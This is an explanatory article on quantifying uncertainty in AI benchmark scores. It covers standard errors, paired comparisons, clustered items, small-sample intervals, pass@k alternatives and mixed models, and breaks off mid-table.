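# Model-based statistical inference versus descriptive benchmarks in AI evaluation

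## What does a benchmark score claim, and where does inference begin?

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks and a rule for grading the answers. Developers run an AI system on the collection and publish the percentage it passes. Leaderboards rank systems by that percentage, companies put it in release announcements, and buyers and governments use it to judge what a system can do. It usually appears without error bars. Miller (2024), of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluators customarily print the best result in bold but don't necessarily check whether its lead could be due to chance.

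A bare percentage summarises the observed results. In statistical inference, the evaluator names an underlying quantity and works out how far the results could be from it. Inference is model-based when it uses an explicit probability model of how the passes and failures arose, with assumptions that the evaluator states and checks. People disagree about how much of this benchmarks need, partly because two evaluators can publish the same percentage and mean different things by it.

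### A score of 160 out of 200

In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 programming problems, each problem is an item and each attempt at it is a trial. We call the AI under test the system, because the word engineers usually use, "model", could be confused with a statistical model. Most such systems are large language models (LLMs), which compose an answer by drawing one fragment of text after another at random from probabilities they compute. The number of trials therefore matters, because the same system can solve a problem in one trial and fail it in the next.

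Suppose a system gets one trial at each of 200 items and passes 160. Its descriptive score is 80%, which summarizes a row of 200 ones and zeros. In the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) treat every evaluation as a table of such rows, with a row for each system and a column for each item. The 80% is an exact summary of the system's row, so it needs no error bar if the grading is correct.

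Uncertainty arises when someone uses the 80% to draw conclusions about unobserved results. The quantity the evaluation is supposed to estimate is called the estimand. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its expected value over many repetitions of the evaluation. The textbook formula divides the standard deviation of the 200 results by the square root of 200. For passes and failures, this equals the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 200, or 2.8 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, from 74.5% to 85.5%. Over many repetitions, 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

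The recipe does not specify what counts as a repetition. An evaluator could run the system again on the same 200 problems, or write 200 new problems and run it on those. These two kinds of repetition have different true values and standard errors.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement standards, published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues give the two true values separate names. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected accuracy on the fixed items of one benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the distinction is needed because evaluators tend to report one number,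 the proportion correct, without saying which of the two it estimates, and the two need different calculations.

The word "expected" matters in both definitions. Benchmark accuracy is an average over the system's own randomness, so a single run only estimates it. A system with a benchmark accuracy of 78% can easily score 80% in one run. So even a reader who cares only about these 200 problems is making a modest inference.

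In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) describes two kinds of case where it is enough to report performance on the benchmark's own questions. One is a test whose specific content is what matters, like a driving-theory exam with a published list of questions. The other is a set of problems that matter individually, such as famous open problems in mathematics. On most benchmarks, Wang argues, people care about an underlying ability rather than the particular questions, so the choice of questions has to count as a source of error. NIST leaves the decision to the evaluator but notes that evaluators often want to generalize beyond the benchmark's questions.

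In an example from Wang, system A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and system B answers 52. Both are deterministic, so a second run would give the same results, and B's benchmark accuracy is certainly higher. But the lead of two is almost no evidence that B is more accurate on the wider population of questions, because a count near 50 out of 100 has a standard deviation of 5. NIST reports the same pattern on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where some pairs of LLMs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

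### Where the standard error comes from

Both standard errors follow from one short derivation. Let n be the number of items and K the number of trials on each, and write p for the system's chance of passing a particular item. These chances differ from item to item; the variance of p over the population of items is the between-item variance. On any single item a trial is a weighted coin toss with variance p(1 − p), and the average of that quantity over items is the within-item variance. Averaging K trials on one item divides the coin-toss variance by K and does nothing to p. So an item's average result varies, over the choice of item and the K tosses together, by the between-item variance plus the within-item variance divided by K. (This step is the law of total variance.) The score is the mean of n such item averages. If the items come independently of one another, averaging them divides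 the whole sum by n:

variance of the score = between-item variance / n + within-item variance / (n × K)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) proves the result for LLM benchmarks, and Miller derives the same split. Truong and Koyejo trace the idea of separating error by source to generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972.

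That formula is for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, every repetition uses the same items, so differences in their difficulty do not change the score from one repetition to the next. The between-item term drops out, leaving only within-item variance / (n × K).

Back to the 200 problems. Suppose the system always passes 136 of them, never passes 16, and passes the other 48 half the time. Its expected score is 160, or 80%. The between-item variance works out at 0.10 and the within-item variance at 0.06. If the wider population has the same mix of easy, impossible and uncertain items, the standard errors in percentage points are:

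| Trials per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.2 |

The textbook recipe gives the 2.8 in the top row, so its intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the example, 152 of the 200 results cannot change on a rerun of the same benchmark. Only the 48 uncertain items can, and the number of passes among them fluctuates by about 3.5, which is 1.7 points. The recipe also counts the spread between the 136 easy items and the 16 impossible ones, which would matter only if another draw of items could have brought a different mix. NIST's plot for GPQA-Diamond also shows that the usual intervals are much wider than valid ones for benchmark accuracy.

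One trial per item is not enough to estimate the smaller standard error, however. For passes and failures, the two variances add up to the mean times one minus the mean, here 0.16, and a single run gives only that sum. A deterministic system that passes the same 160 items every time could produce the same record, and its benchmark accuracy would have a standard error of zero. To separate the variances, the evaluator needs either at least two trials on each item or direct access to the system's probabilities for each answer. With repeated trials, the evaluator should measure the spread among the trials of each item and average over items. A cruder method is to run the whole benchmark several times and take the standard deviation of the totals. Wang simulated both methods on 100 items with five trials each and found that the cruder estimate had about 500 times the variance.

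Adding trials per item shrinks the standard error of benchmark accuracy towards zero, but the standard error of generalized accuracy has a floor. In the invented benchmark that floor is 2.2 points, and ten trials per item already bring the error within a tenth of a point of it. If the evaluator could run the same 2,000 trials on 2,000 different items, one trial each, the standard error would be 0.9 points. Miller's rule is to stop adding trials once the within-item variance divided by K is small next to the between-item variance. How soon that happens depends on the benchmark. In Miller's worked case, where the chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 1, repeated trials can remove up to two thirds of the variance, and two trials per item already remove a third. In the invented benchmark they can remove at most three eighths.

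Real results follow the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open LLM from Meta, on IFEval, which has 541 prompts that test whether a system follows explicit instructions. The standard error was 1.87 points with one answer per prompt and 1.51 with fifty. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark with 12,187 items, it was 0.45 with one answer and 0.39 with fifty. The standard error depends mostly on the size of the benchmark. The two IFEval figures also come from different settings. The single answers came from greedy decoding, in which the system always takes the most probable next fragment of text, and the fifty came from random sampling. The score was 74.5% with greedy decoding and 71.1% with random sampling. The setting changes how the system behaves, so a complete estimand has to include it.

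### Counting the wrong units

With ten trials per item, the evaluator has 2,000 results. Using 2,000 as the sample size in the textbook standard error formula gives 0.9 points, which is wrong for both estimands. It is too small for generalized accuracy, where the correct value is 2.3, because ten trials on one problem are not ten independent problems. It is too large for benchmark accuracy, where the correct value is 0.5. Miller explicitly warns against pooling trials this way.

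Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show that the certainty of a ranking depends on the choice of unit. They took results for 15 LLMs on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 100 questions from each subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 results per LLM. When they treated each result as its own unit, the LLMs separated cleanly. When they averaged within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as the units, the scores stayed the same but the intervals overlapped, and three LLMs could each have ranked fourth. Treating the 100 prompt wordings as the units separated the LLMs cleanly again, which suggests that rankings on this exam depend much more on the subject than on the phrasing.

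Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that the result-by-result analysis supports claims only about that evaluation set. Their comparison also shows that the phrase "similar items" is ambiguous. It can mean new questions on a subject MMLU covers, such as virology, or questions on a subject it never covered, and the uncertainty is larger in the second case. Generalized accuracy is therefore a single estimand only when the population of questions is specified.

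Wang's criticism of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, involves the same question of units. The benchmark's creators based their confidence intervals on variation from run to run, and Wang calls the intervals incorrect because they leave out the choice of tasks. Wang is right if readers take the score to describe command-line work in general, as most probably do. If the score describes only accuracy on the benchmark itself, though, the intervals measure the right source of variation and lack only a label saying what they cover.

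### The population behind the items

Generalized accuracy presupposes a population from which the items were drawn, and the formula requires that draw to be random. Miller acknowledges that this is an assumption and calls the population "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) similarly assumes that questions are independent draws from one distribution. Truong and Koyejo treat a coding benchmark with 200 items as a sample of every coding problem anyone could pose, which is true in a loose sense, but nobody has a list of all those problems to sample from.

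Benchmark authors mostly do not sample at random from smaller pools either. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark articles, found that 17.1% used at least some random sampling, including 7.0% that used only random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking items from datasets that were easy to get, and 27.0% did so in part. It is also doubtful that the items are independent. Zhang and colleagues concede that items can come from the same subject or source, in which case 200 items carry less information than 200 independent draws would.

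None of this shows up in the standard error. An author who downloads the 200 handiest exam questions gets the same 2.8 points as one who draws 200 at random from a complete catalogue, because the formula measures only the luck of a random draw and not the slant of a selective one. A larger benchmark does not help, since it can repeat the slant with more decimal places. (Whether the items capture the capability in the benchmark's title is a further question again.)

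The assumption can still be useful if the evaluator reads it narrowly, taking the population to be the items that the same authors, following the same procedure, would have produced on another occasion. An interval for generalized accuracy then indicates how far the score might move on a second edition of the benchmark. That is weaker than a claim about programming ability, but it helps when choosing between two systems one point apart. Benchmark accuracy doesn't require a population, which is the main argument for settling for it when the items were collected haphazardly.

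### Three levels of ambition

Evaluators can simply describe a result, as in "The system passed 160 of 200 items, one trial each, under these settings." That statement is complete and depends only on correct grading and honest reporting, but it doesn't justify expecting the system to pass 160 items next time.

Inference begins when the evaluator names an estimand other than the record itself. The least demanding method computes an estimate and an interval from averages and variances, without regression, as with the invented benchmark. It assumes only that trials are independent, that there are enough items for the normal approximation behind the 1.96 to hold, and, for generalized accuracy, that the items behave like random draws. Dobriban points out that evaluation at this level is the standard problem of inferring a population mean, for which statisticians have long had methods.

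Model-based inference adds a description of how each result came about. Regression-free methods also rely on a model, though a small one. Zhang and colleagues derive their variance formula by assuming that each item has its own probability of a pass, drawn from some distribution, and that each trial passes or fails independently with that probability. The formula uses only the distribution's mean and variance, so evaluators don't need to specify its shape. An evaluator who specifies more, such as how item difficulty is distributed or how a system's ability and an item's difficulty combine, can estimate those quantities as well as the average. NIST recommends that evaluators adopt such a model openly and disclose its assumptions. The mixed models it tried on 22 LLMs gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data.

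## How much uncertainty can be stated without a full statistical model?

Miller's 2024 paper introduced many of the regression-free methods to language-model evaluation. The formulas come from experiment design and the social sciences, where researchers have used them for decades. Miller covers the standard error of an average, items that come in groups, comparisons of two systems on the same items, and the number of items a benchmark needs. Later researchers have mostly worked on cases these formulas handle badly, especially benchmarks with few items or few groups.

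### Comparing two systems on the same items

Suppose a second system, B, attempts the same 200 invented programming problems, one trial each, and passes 154. System A passed 160, so A leads by 3 points. Item by item, the results are:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 140 | 20 |
| A fails | 14 | 26 |

An evaluator who has only the two totals must treat the scores as independent. Their variances then add, so standard errors of 2.8 and 3.0 points combine to 4.1, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −5.0 to 11.0 points.

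With the table, the evaluator can make a paired comparison. Each item counts +1 if only A passes it, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they agree. The average of these 200 numbers is again 3 points. Their standard deviation is 0.41, and dividing by the square root of 200 gives a standard error of 2.9 points. The interval shrinks by nearly 30%, to between −2.7 and 8.7 points, but still includes zero.

The unpaired formula allows for A getting easy items while B gets hard ones, which can't happen when both get the same items. The paired variance is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance of the results. In the example, the correlation between A's and B's results is 0.50, which halves the variance. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated systems, because the same questions tend to be hard for different systems, and recommends publishing the correlation alongside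 the two standard errors. Readers can then calculate the paired standard error without the item-level data.

This gain applies only to generalized accuracy. Item difficulty is not a source of error in benchmark accuracy, so pairing has no such error to cancel.

### How many items would settle it?

A power calculation gives the number of items needed to detect a lead of a chosen size. The evaluator picks a false-positive rate, usually 5%, and a power, which is the chance of detecting the lead if it is real, usually 80%. For those two choices, Miller's formula comes to

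number of items = 7.85 × variance of the per-item difference / (lead)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. In the example the variance is 0.169, so confirming a 3-point lead would take about 1,475 items. With 200 items, the smallest lead the evaluator could detect four times out of five is 8.1 points. A true 3-point lead would show up as significant less than one time in five, so the inconclusive result says little about whether A is better.

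Miller's worked example requires 969 items to detect a 3-point lead, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. The 969 figure assumes the evaluator can read each system's exact probability of a correct answer, which removes the within-item variance. In most evaluations of long answers, the evaluator can't do this. If those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's other examples, sampling one answer per item quadruples the requirement to about 3,900 items. Sampling ten answers per item reduces it to about 1,260.

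Miller advises against switching to greedy decoding to remove the randomness. On a true-or-false test where the model's chances of answering each item correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy decoding turns every chance above one half into a certain pass and every chance below it into a certain failure. This triples the between-item variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one trial is still 1/4, but running more trials can no longer reduce it.

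### Items that come in groups

These formulas assume independent items, but many benchmarks include related items by design. Reading tests, for instance, have several questions about the same passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage is likely to fail several of them.

Clustered standard errors correct for correlation between items in the same group. The ordinary formula adds up the squared deviations of each item's score from the average. The clustered formula also adds the products of the deviations for every pair of items in the same group. When items in a group tend to pass or fail together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they always pass or fail together, each group counts as one observation.

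Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic's systems. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, where 250 mathematics problems each appear in ten languages, and only 1.1 on the reading test RACE-H. Meta's report on its Llama 3 systems was one of the few to publish intervals, but Miller thinks those for reading comprehension are probably too narrow because they don't account for clustering.

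When planning a study, survey statisticians estimate that grouping multiplies the variance of an average score by roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the share of the variance in item scores that lies between groups. If the 200 programming problems came from 20 code repositories, ten from each, and ρ were 0.2, the variance of the average would be 2.8 times as large, and the benchmark would be about as informative as 71 independent problems.

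The clustered formula needs many groups because it estimates the variation between groups from those in the sample. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested what happens with few groups, using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems generated from templates. Qiu scored a small open system on 100 problems drawn either from 100 templates or from ten templates with ten variants each. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, and its coverage, the share of draws in which it contained the true score, fell from 99% to 51% with ten templates.

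Resampling whole templates, which is similar to using clustered standard errors, raised coverage to only 85%. Qiu also drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, resampling repositories gave zero coverage, because a sample from one repository contains no variation between repositories.

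Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. A pilot on 15 other questions restored coverage to at least 93% on GSM-Symbolic. On SWE-bench, the public results of ten earlier submissions were enough. But an estimate of ρ from one benchmark does not transfer to another. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance on GSM-Symbolic, while repositories typically accounted for 3% on SWE-bench. ρ also varies between systems, so the SWE-bench figure is a planning value for a typical submission.

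### Few items, or scores near 0 and 100%

The 1.96 in these intervals relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. The approximation is poor with few items, and worse when the score is near 0 or 100%. Near those extremes the distribution is skewed, and the standard error, which is calculated from the observed score, falls to zero at 0 and 100%. A system that passes 20 of 20 items therefore gets an interval from 100% to 100%, while one that passes 19 gets 85% to 105%. With 20 items, the upper end exceeds 100% whenever the score is above about 84% but below 100%. With 200 items, this happens only when the score is above about 98%.

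Small benchmarks are common because difficult items are expensive to write. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites the AIME competition, with 15 mathematics problems, and MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning contests. The paper adds that evaluators often split large benchmarks into small subtasks and report each separately.

Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true pass rate. They drew 100 true pass rates evenly from 0 to 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. The normal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 items and less often at smaller sizes. The failures are concentrated at pass rates near 0 and 1, so the average shortfall of 2.5 points understates the problem there. Bowyer and colleagues call this performance "fairly catastrophic",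 which seems strong for the average alone.

They recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian credible interval. The Wilson interval contains every pass rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that pass rate instead of the score. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. For the Bayesian interval, the evaluator starts from a prior distribution, here one that treats all pass rates as equally likely, and updates it with the results. This gives 84% to 99.9% for 20 out of 20. For system A's 160 out of 200, the Wilson interval is 73.9% to 85.0%, close to the textbook formula's 74.5% to 85.5%. Neither replacement has a disadvantage on large benchmarks, so evaluators don't have to decide how many items are enough for the CLT.

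The simulations for grouped items and paired comparisons are harder to interpret. Only the Bayesian methods built for those cases had the right coverage at small sample sizes, but the simulated data came from the same distributions those methods assume, which guarantees that credible intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched priors and found that Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as the CLT's. The Wilson interval did well without using a prior, so the advice for a single pass rate still holds.

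### What evalstats recommends

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a broader comparison to set the defaults of evalstats, a free Python package for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo simulated pass/fail results from twelve fixed pass rates between 2% and 98%, as well as fractional scores and ratings from 1 to 5. In simulated comparisons between systems, Arawjo varied the true gap and the amount of noise. As a check on real data, Arawjo drew small random subsets from large benchmarks that systems had already completed and treated the full-benchmark average as the true value. The table shows how often 95% intervals for a single pass rate contained the true rate.

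| Items | Textbook, simulated | Textbook, real | Wilson, simulated | Wilson, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 84.9% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 90.7% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

The textbook interval does much worse on the simulated data because many of the simulated pass rates are close to 0% or 100%. A system with a true pass rate of 2% fails all 15 items about 74% of the time, and the interval then has zero width. On real benchmarks, the formula is nearly right at 100 items and clearly wrong at 15. Safety tests that look for rare failures are closer to the simulated case.

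The bootstrap, which many evaluation tools use, does not solve the problem. It draws a new set of items from the observed ones, with replacement, thousands of times, recalculates the score each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. If a system passed all 20 items, every resample also has 20 passes, and the interval again has no width. For paired pass/fail comparisons, Arawjo found that the standard bootstrap interval covered the true difference only 63% of the time at 15 items and 89% at 100, and advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. Miller considers them unnecessary for plain averages on large benchmarks and reserves them for complicated sampling schemes or estimators, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Even for the F1 score, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals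 were too narrow on small samples.

For a single pass rate, evalstats uses the Wilson interval. For paired pass/fail results, it uses the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary item to each of the two counts of disagreement and applies roughly the paired formula. For the comparison of A and B, this gives an interval of −2.8 to 8.8 points. Arawjo prefers it to Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian paired method because it runs much faster and its coverage never fell below 91.7% in any simulated scenario, compared with a low of 89.0% for the Bayesian method. The choice is close, though, because the Bayesian method detected real differences slightly more often (24% compared with 20%). For fractional scores, the package computes a t-interval on a transformed scale, which keeps the interval between 0 and 1. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

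Its default significance test for two systems is a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the items that exactly one system passed. A and B have 34 such items, which should split like coin tosses if the systems were equally good. A split of 20 to 14 is not unusual, with a p-value of 0.31.

When many systems are compared, one comparison in twenty will look significant by chance even if all the systems are equal. The package widens the intervals with the Šidák correction, so that all of them together hold with 95% probability. In Arawjo's demonstration, eight prompts for one small LLM make 28 pairs, so each interval has to be set at 99.8%. With 20 items, picking the highest bar on a chart chose an inferior prompt 43% of the time, and the corrected intervals ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of draws. With 80 items, they ruled it out in 97%. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python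 library of Miller's methods, reports that in a public comparison of several systems, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction.

Arawjo ran the whole package 717,600 times on simulated data and found coverage close to 95% throughout. The data came from the same generator that Arawjo had used to choose the defaults, so the test shows that the parts work together but is weaker evidence of how the package would perform on unfamiliar kinds of data.

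### A Bayesian replacement for pass@k

Evaluators often report pass@k for mathematics and coding tasks. This is the chance that at least one of k trials at an item succeeds, averaged over items. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k is noisy when k is close to the number of trials available, and that its variance has no simple formula. They propose instead using a Bayesian method to estimate the average chance of success on one trial.

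The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to possible mixes of outcomes, such as correct, partly correct and refused. The uniform version has the same effect as adding one imaginary result to each category. With only pass and fail, if the system passes an item c times in N trials, its estimated chance of passing that item is q = (c + 1) / (N + 2). The benchmark estimate is the average of q over all M items, and its variance is the sum of q(1 − q) / (N + 3) over the items, divided by M². Evaluators can give partial credit by weighting the categories, and they can calculate the interval without a simulation.

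Hariri and colleagues tested the method on 11 LLMs and four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 trials per item. On one set, rankings by the new estimate settled into their final order after about 27 trials on average, compared with 48 for pass@k. On another, the figures were 44 and 70. But they also prove that, with a uniform prior, the new estimate always ranks systems in the same order as average accuracy. Evaluators can therefore get the same faster convergence without a prior by using average accuracy instead of pass@k. The comparison also favours methods that estimate the average, because the reference ranking was itself the average over all 80 trials.

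The uniform prior also distorts the level of the score. The invented benchmark from earlier has 48 uncertain items and a benchmark accuracy of 80%. With ten trials per item, the method estimates 75%, and its 95% interval of about 73.7% to 76.3% excludes the true value. This happens because a uniform prior on each of 200 items amounts to a firm belief that their average lies within about 4 points of 50%. Bowyer and colleagues instead put one uniform prior on the overall pass rate, which moves the estimate for 160 passes out of 200 only from 80% to 79.7%. The distortion does not change the ranking of systems with equal numbers of trials. An evaluator who reports a level, however, should centre the interval on the plain average. Hariri and colleagues note that a scaling factor converts their standard deviation into one for that average.

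These intervals describe only benchmark accuracy, since the method treats the test set as fixed. Pass@k measures something different, which matters to a user who can check several answers and keep the one that works. Reliable intervals are harder to construct for pass@k. When Qiu applied the widening method to pass@16 with ten templates, coverage reached only 76%.

### Where averages run out

Clustered standard errors handle one level of grouping. If questions belong to passages and passages to subjects, an evaluator can cluster by subject and get a valid interval, provided there are many subjects. That interval reflects the total uncertainty but doesn't separate the shares that come from subjects, passages and repeated trials. An evaluator needs those shares to decide whether to add subjects or trials. Some sources of variation also aren't nested. In Neuhof and Benjamini's results on the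 MMLU exam, every prompt wording appeared with every subject, so no single grouping contains both. The package evalstats accepts repeated runs, but Arawjo left validating those intervals to later work.

Comparing systems that were tested on different items is a more basic problem. Miller's unpaired formula works if both sets of items are random samples from the same population. Often they aren't, because developers test new systems on newer and harder benchmarks. If A passes 80% of one set and B passes 60% of a harder one, the 20-point gap reflects both the systems' abilities and the sets' difficulty, and adding items only makes the estimate of that combined effect more precise. To separate the two, an evaluator needs a link between the sets, such as shared items or other systems that were tested on both, and an assumption about how ability and difficulty combine to produce a pass.

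## What do mixed and hierarchical models add to an average?

A mixed model describes individual trials instead of their total. It gives each trial a probability of success that depends on the system, the item and the test conditions, and the evaluator estimates the effect of each from the recorded passes and failures. Like simpler methods, the fitted model yields an average, but it also provides item difficulties, the effect of a setting, and the share of the variation from each source. NIST describes such models as established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators.

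### From log-odds to a mixed model

The starting point is logistic regression, which works with log-odds instead of percentages. The odds of a pass are the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, an 80% chance 1.39 and a 95% chance 2.94. On this scale, effects can add up without ever pushing a chance above 100%. The simplest useful version is

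log-odds of a pass = system effect + item effect

If a system's effect is 2, it passes an item of average difficulty 88% of the time. It passes an item 2 units harder 50% of the time and one 2 units easier 98% of the time. The item effects are the same for all systems, so comparisons between systems are automatically paired.

A mixed model treats the item effects as random draws from one distribution, usually a normal distribution centred on zero, and estimates its standard deviation. Statisticians call these random effects. If the evaluator instead estimated a separate effect for every item, the best-fitting value would be infinite for any item that all systems pass, and the estimates would give no basis for claims about items outside the benchmark. The system effects, which the evaluator does estimate one by one, are fixed effects, and a model with both kinds is a generalized linear mixed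 model (GLMM).

The distribution of item effects represents the wider population of items, so generalized accuracy is the pass rate averaged over that distribution. If item effects have a standard deviation of 2, the system in the example has a generalized accuracy of about 78%. This is below its 88% pass rate on an average item because hard items reduce the pass rate more than easy items raise it.

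Evaluators can also add terms for an item's subject or domain, or for reasoning effort, the amount of computation an LLM spends before it answers. When items are grouped into subjects and subjects into domains, the model is called hierarchical or multilevel. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses three such levels for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The levels are scenarios, instances of a scenario, and repeated samples of an instance. This separates random variation between runs of the same task from differences between tasks.

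When systems attempt each item more than once, the model needs one more term, an effect for each combination of system and item. Without it, the model treats ten trials by one system on one item as independent, given the system's general ability and the item's general difficulty. If the system has a particular weakness on that item, the ten trials contain less information than the model assumes, and the model's intervals are too narrow.

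### Partial pooling

Random effects also change the estimates for groups with little data. Suppose a system passes 80% of programming problems overall, and its true pass rates on different topics have a standard deviation of 10 points. It passes 2 of 5 items on one topic (40%) and 30 of 50 on another (60%). The 40% is based on only five items, but reporting 80% for both topics would ignore the evidence that they differ.

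Partial pooling pulls each topic's estimate toward the overall average, more strongly when the topic has fewer items. If the topic rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points, pooling has the same effect as adding 15 imaginary items to each topic, 12 passed and 3 failed. The first topic, with 2 of 5 items passed, moves from 40% to (2 + 12) / (5 + 15), or 70%. The second, with 30 of 50 passed, moves from 60% to (30 + 12) / (50 + 15), or about 65%, so the first topic now ranks higher. A GLMM makes a similar adjustment on the log-odds scale.

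The size of the adjustment depends on the spread between topics:

| Spread between topics | Imaginary items per topic | Estimate for 2 of 5 | Estimate for 30 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 63 | 77% | 71% |
| 10 points | 15 | 70% | 65% |
| 20 points | 3 | 55% | 61% |

The model estimates this spread from the topics. Thirty topics are enough for a reasonable estimate, but with only four, the result for the small topic depends heavily on what the evaluator assumed about the spread beforehand.

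### Priors and checks

In a Bayesian analysis, that assumption is a prior distribution for the spread. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) sets out a Bayesian workflow for AI evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. A computer draws thousands of samples from the posterior, the distribution of the unknown effects given the prior and the results. It uses several random walks, called chains, that start separately and should settle on the same distribution. A statistic called R-hat compares the chains and should be close to 1.

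Agreement between chains shows only that the computer solved the model it was given. In a prior predictive check, the evaluator simulates results from the prior before fitting the model and sees whether they are plausible. In a posterior predictive check, the evaluator simulates results from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones, for example by counting the items that a system passes on every trial. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the first check and mention the second, but do not include the second in their paper.

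Researchers can choose between statistical models with the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well each model would predict new data and penalizes flexibility. New data can mean another trial on the same items or a trial on new ones. Generalized accuracy concerns new items, so a more direct test is to fit each model without some of the items and then predict the results on those.

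### NIST's demonstration on 22 systems

Keller and colleagues tested GLMMs on simulated data and on 22 LLMs with three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual general-knowledge exam). On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the plain averages. The GLMM gave the narrowest intervals, followed by the regression-free method and then the textbook formula.

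The first reduction comes from running more trials per item and needs no regression. The second has to come from the GLMM's assumptions, since both methods used the same results. NIST accordingly claims the gain only for GLMMs that are "well specified". An evaluator has to specify the shape of the item distribution, among other things. In the earlier example, a normal distribution of item effects gave an accuracy of 78%. If half the items were 2 units harder than average and half 2 units easier, the mean and standard deviation would be the same, but accuracy would be 74%.

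The GLMM also estimated the difficulty of each question. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 LLMs than physics or biology questions. Questions that their writers had labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level had nearly the same median difficulty. NIST suggests that LLMs may find different questions difficult than humans do, or that the labels may be wrong even for humans. Difficulty estimates can also help evaluators find faulty questions. Raw pass rates would put the questions in the same order if every system had the same number of trials on every question, so the model is more useful when some results are missing.

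NIST used variance decomposition to compare two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of LLMs averaged about 83%. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the fallacy questions, the LLMs' performance on the penguin questions varied less between trials of the same question and more from one question to another. In an extreme version, a system would always pass 83% of the penguin questions and always fail the rest, but would pass each fallacy question in 83% of trials.

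For pass/fail results with a given average, the between-question and within-question variances have a fixed sum, so a higher value of one means a lower value of the other. More trials per question would substantially reduce the error on Formal Fallacies, while Penguins in a Table would need more questions. Evaluators with repeated trials can separate the two variances without a generalized linear mixed model, but they need regression when several sources of variation are crossed.

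### Separating an LLM from its harness

An agent's score depends on its harness, which is the software, prompts and tools through which the LLM works on a task. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fitted a Bayesian mixed model to 29,923 results from nine agent benchmarks, with 54 LLMs and 13 harnesses. They counted the same LLM at different reasoning efforts as different LLMs. The table gives some of the estimated standard deviations on the log-odds scale.

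| Source of variation | Standard deviation | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Items within a benchmark | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 |
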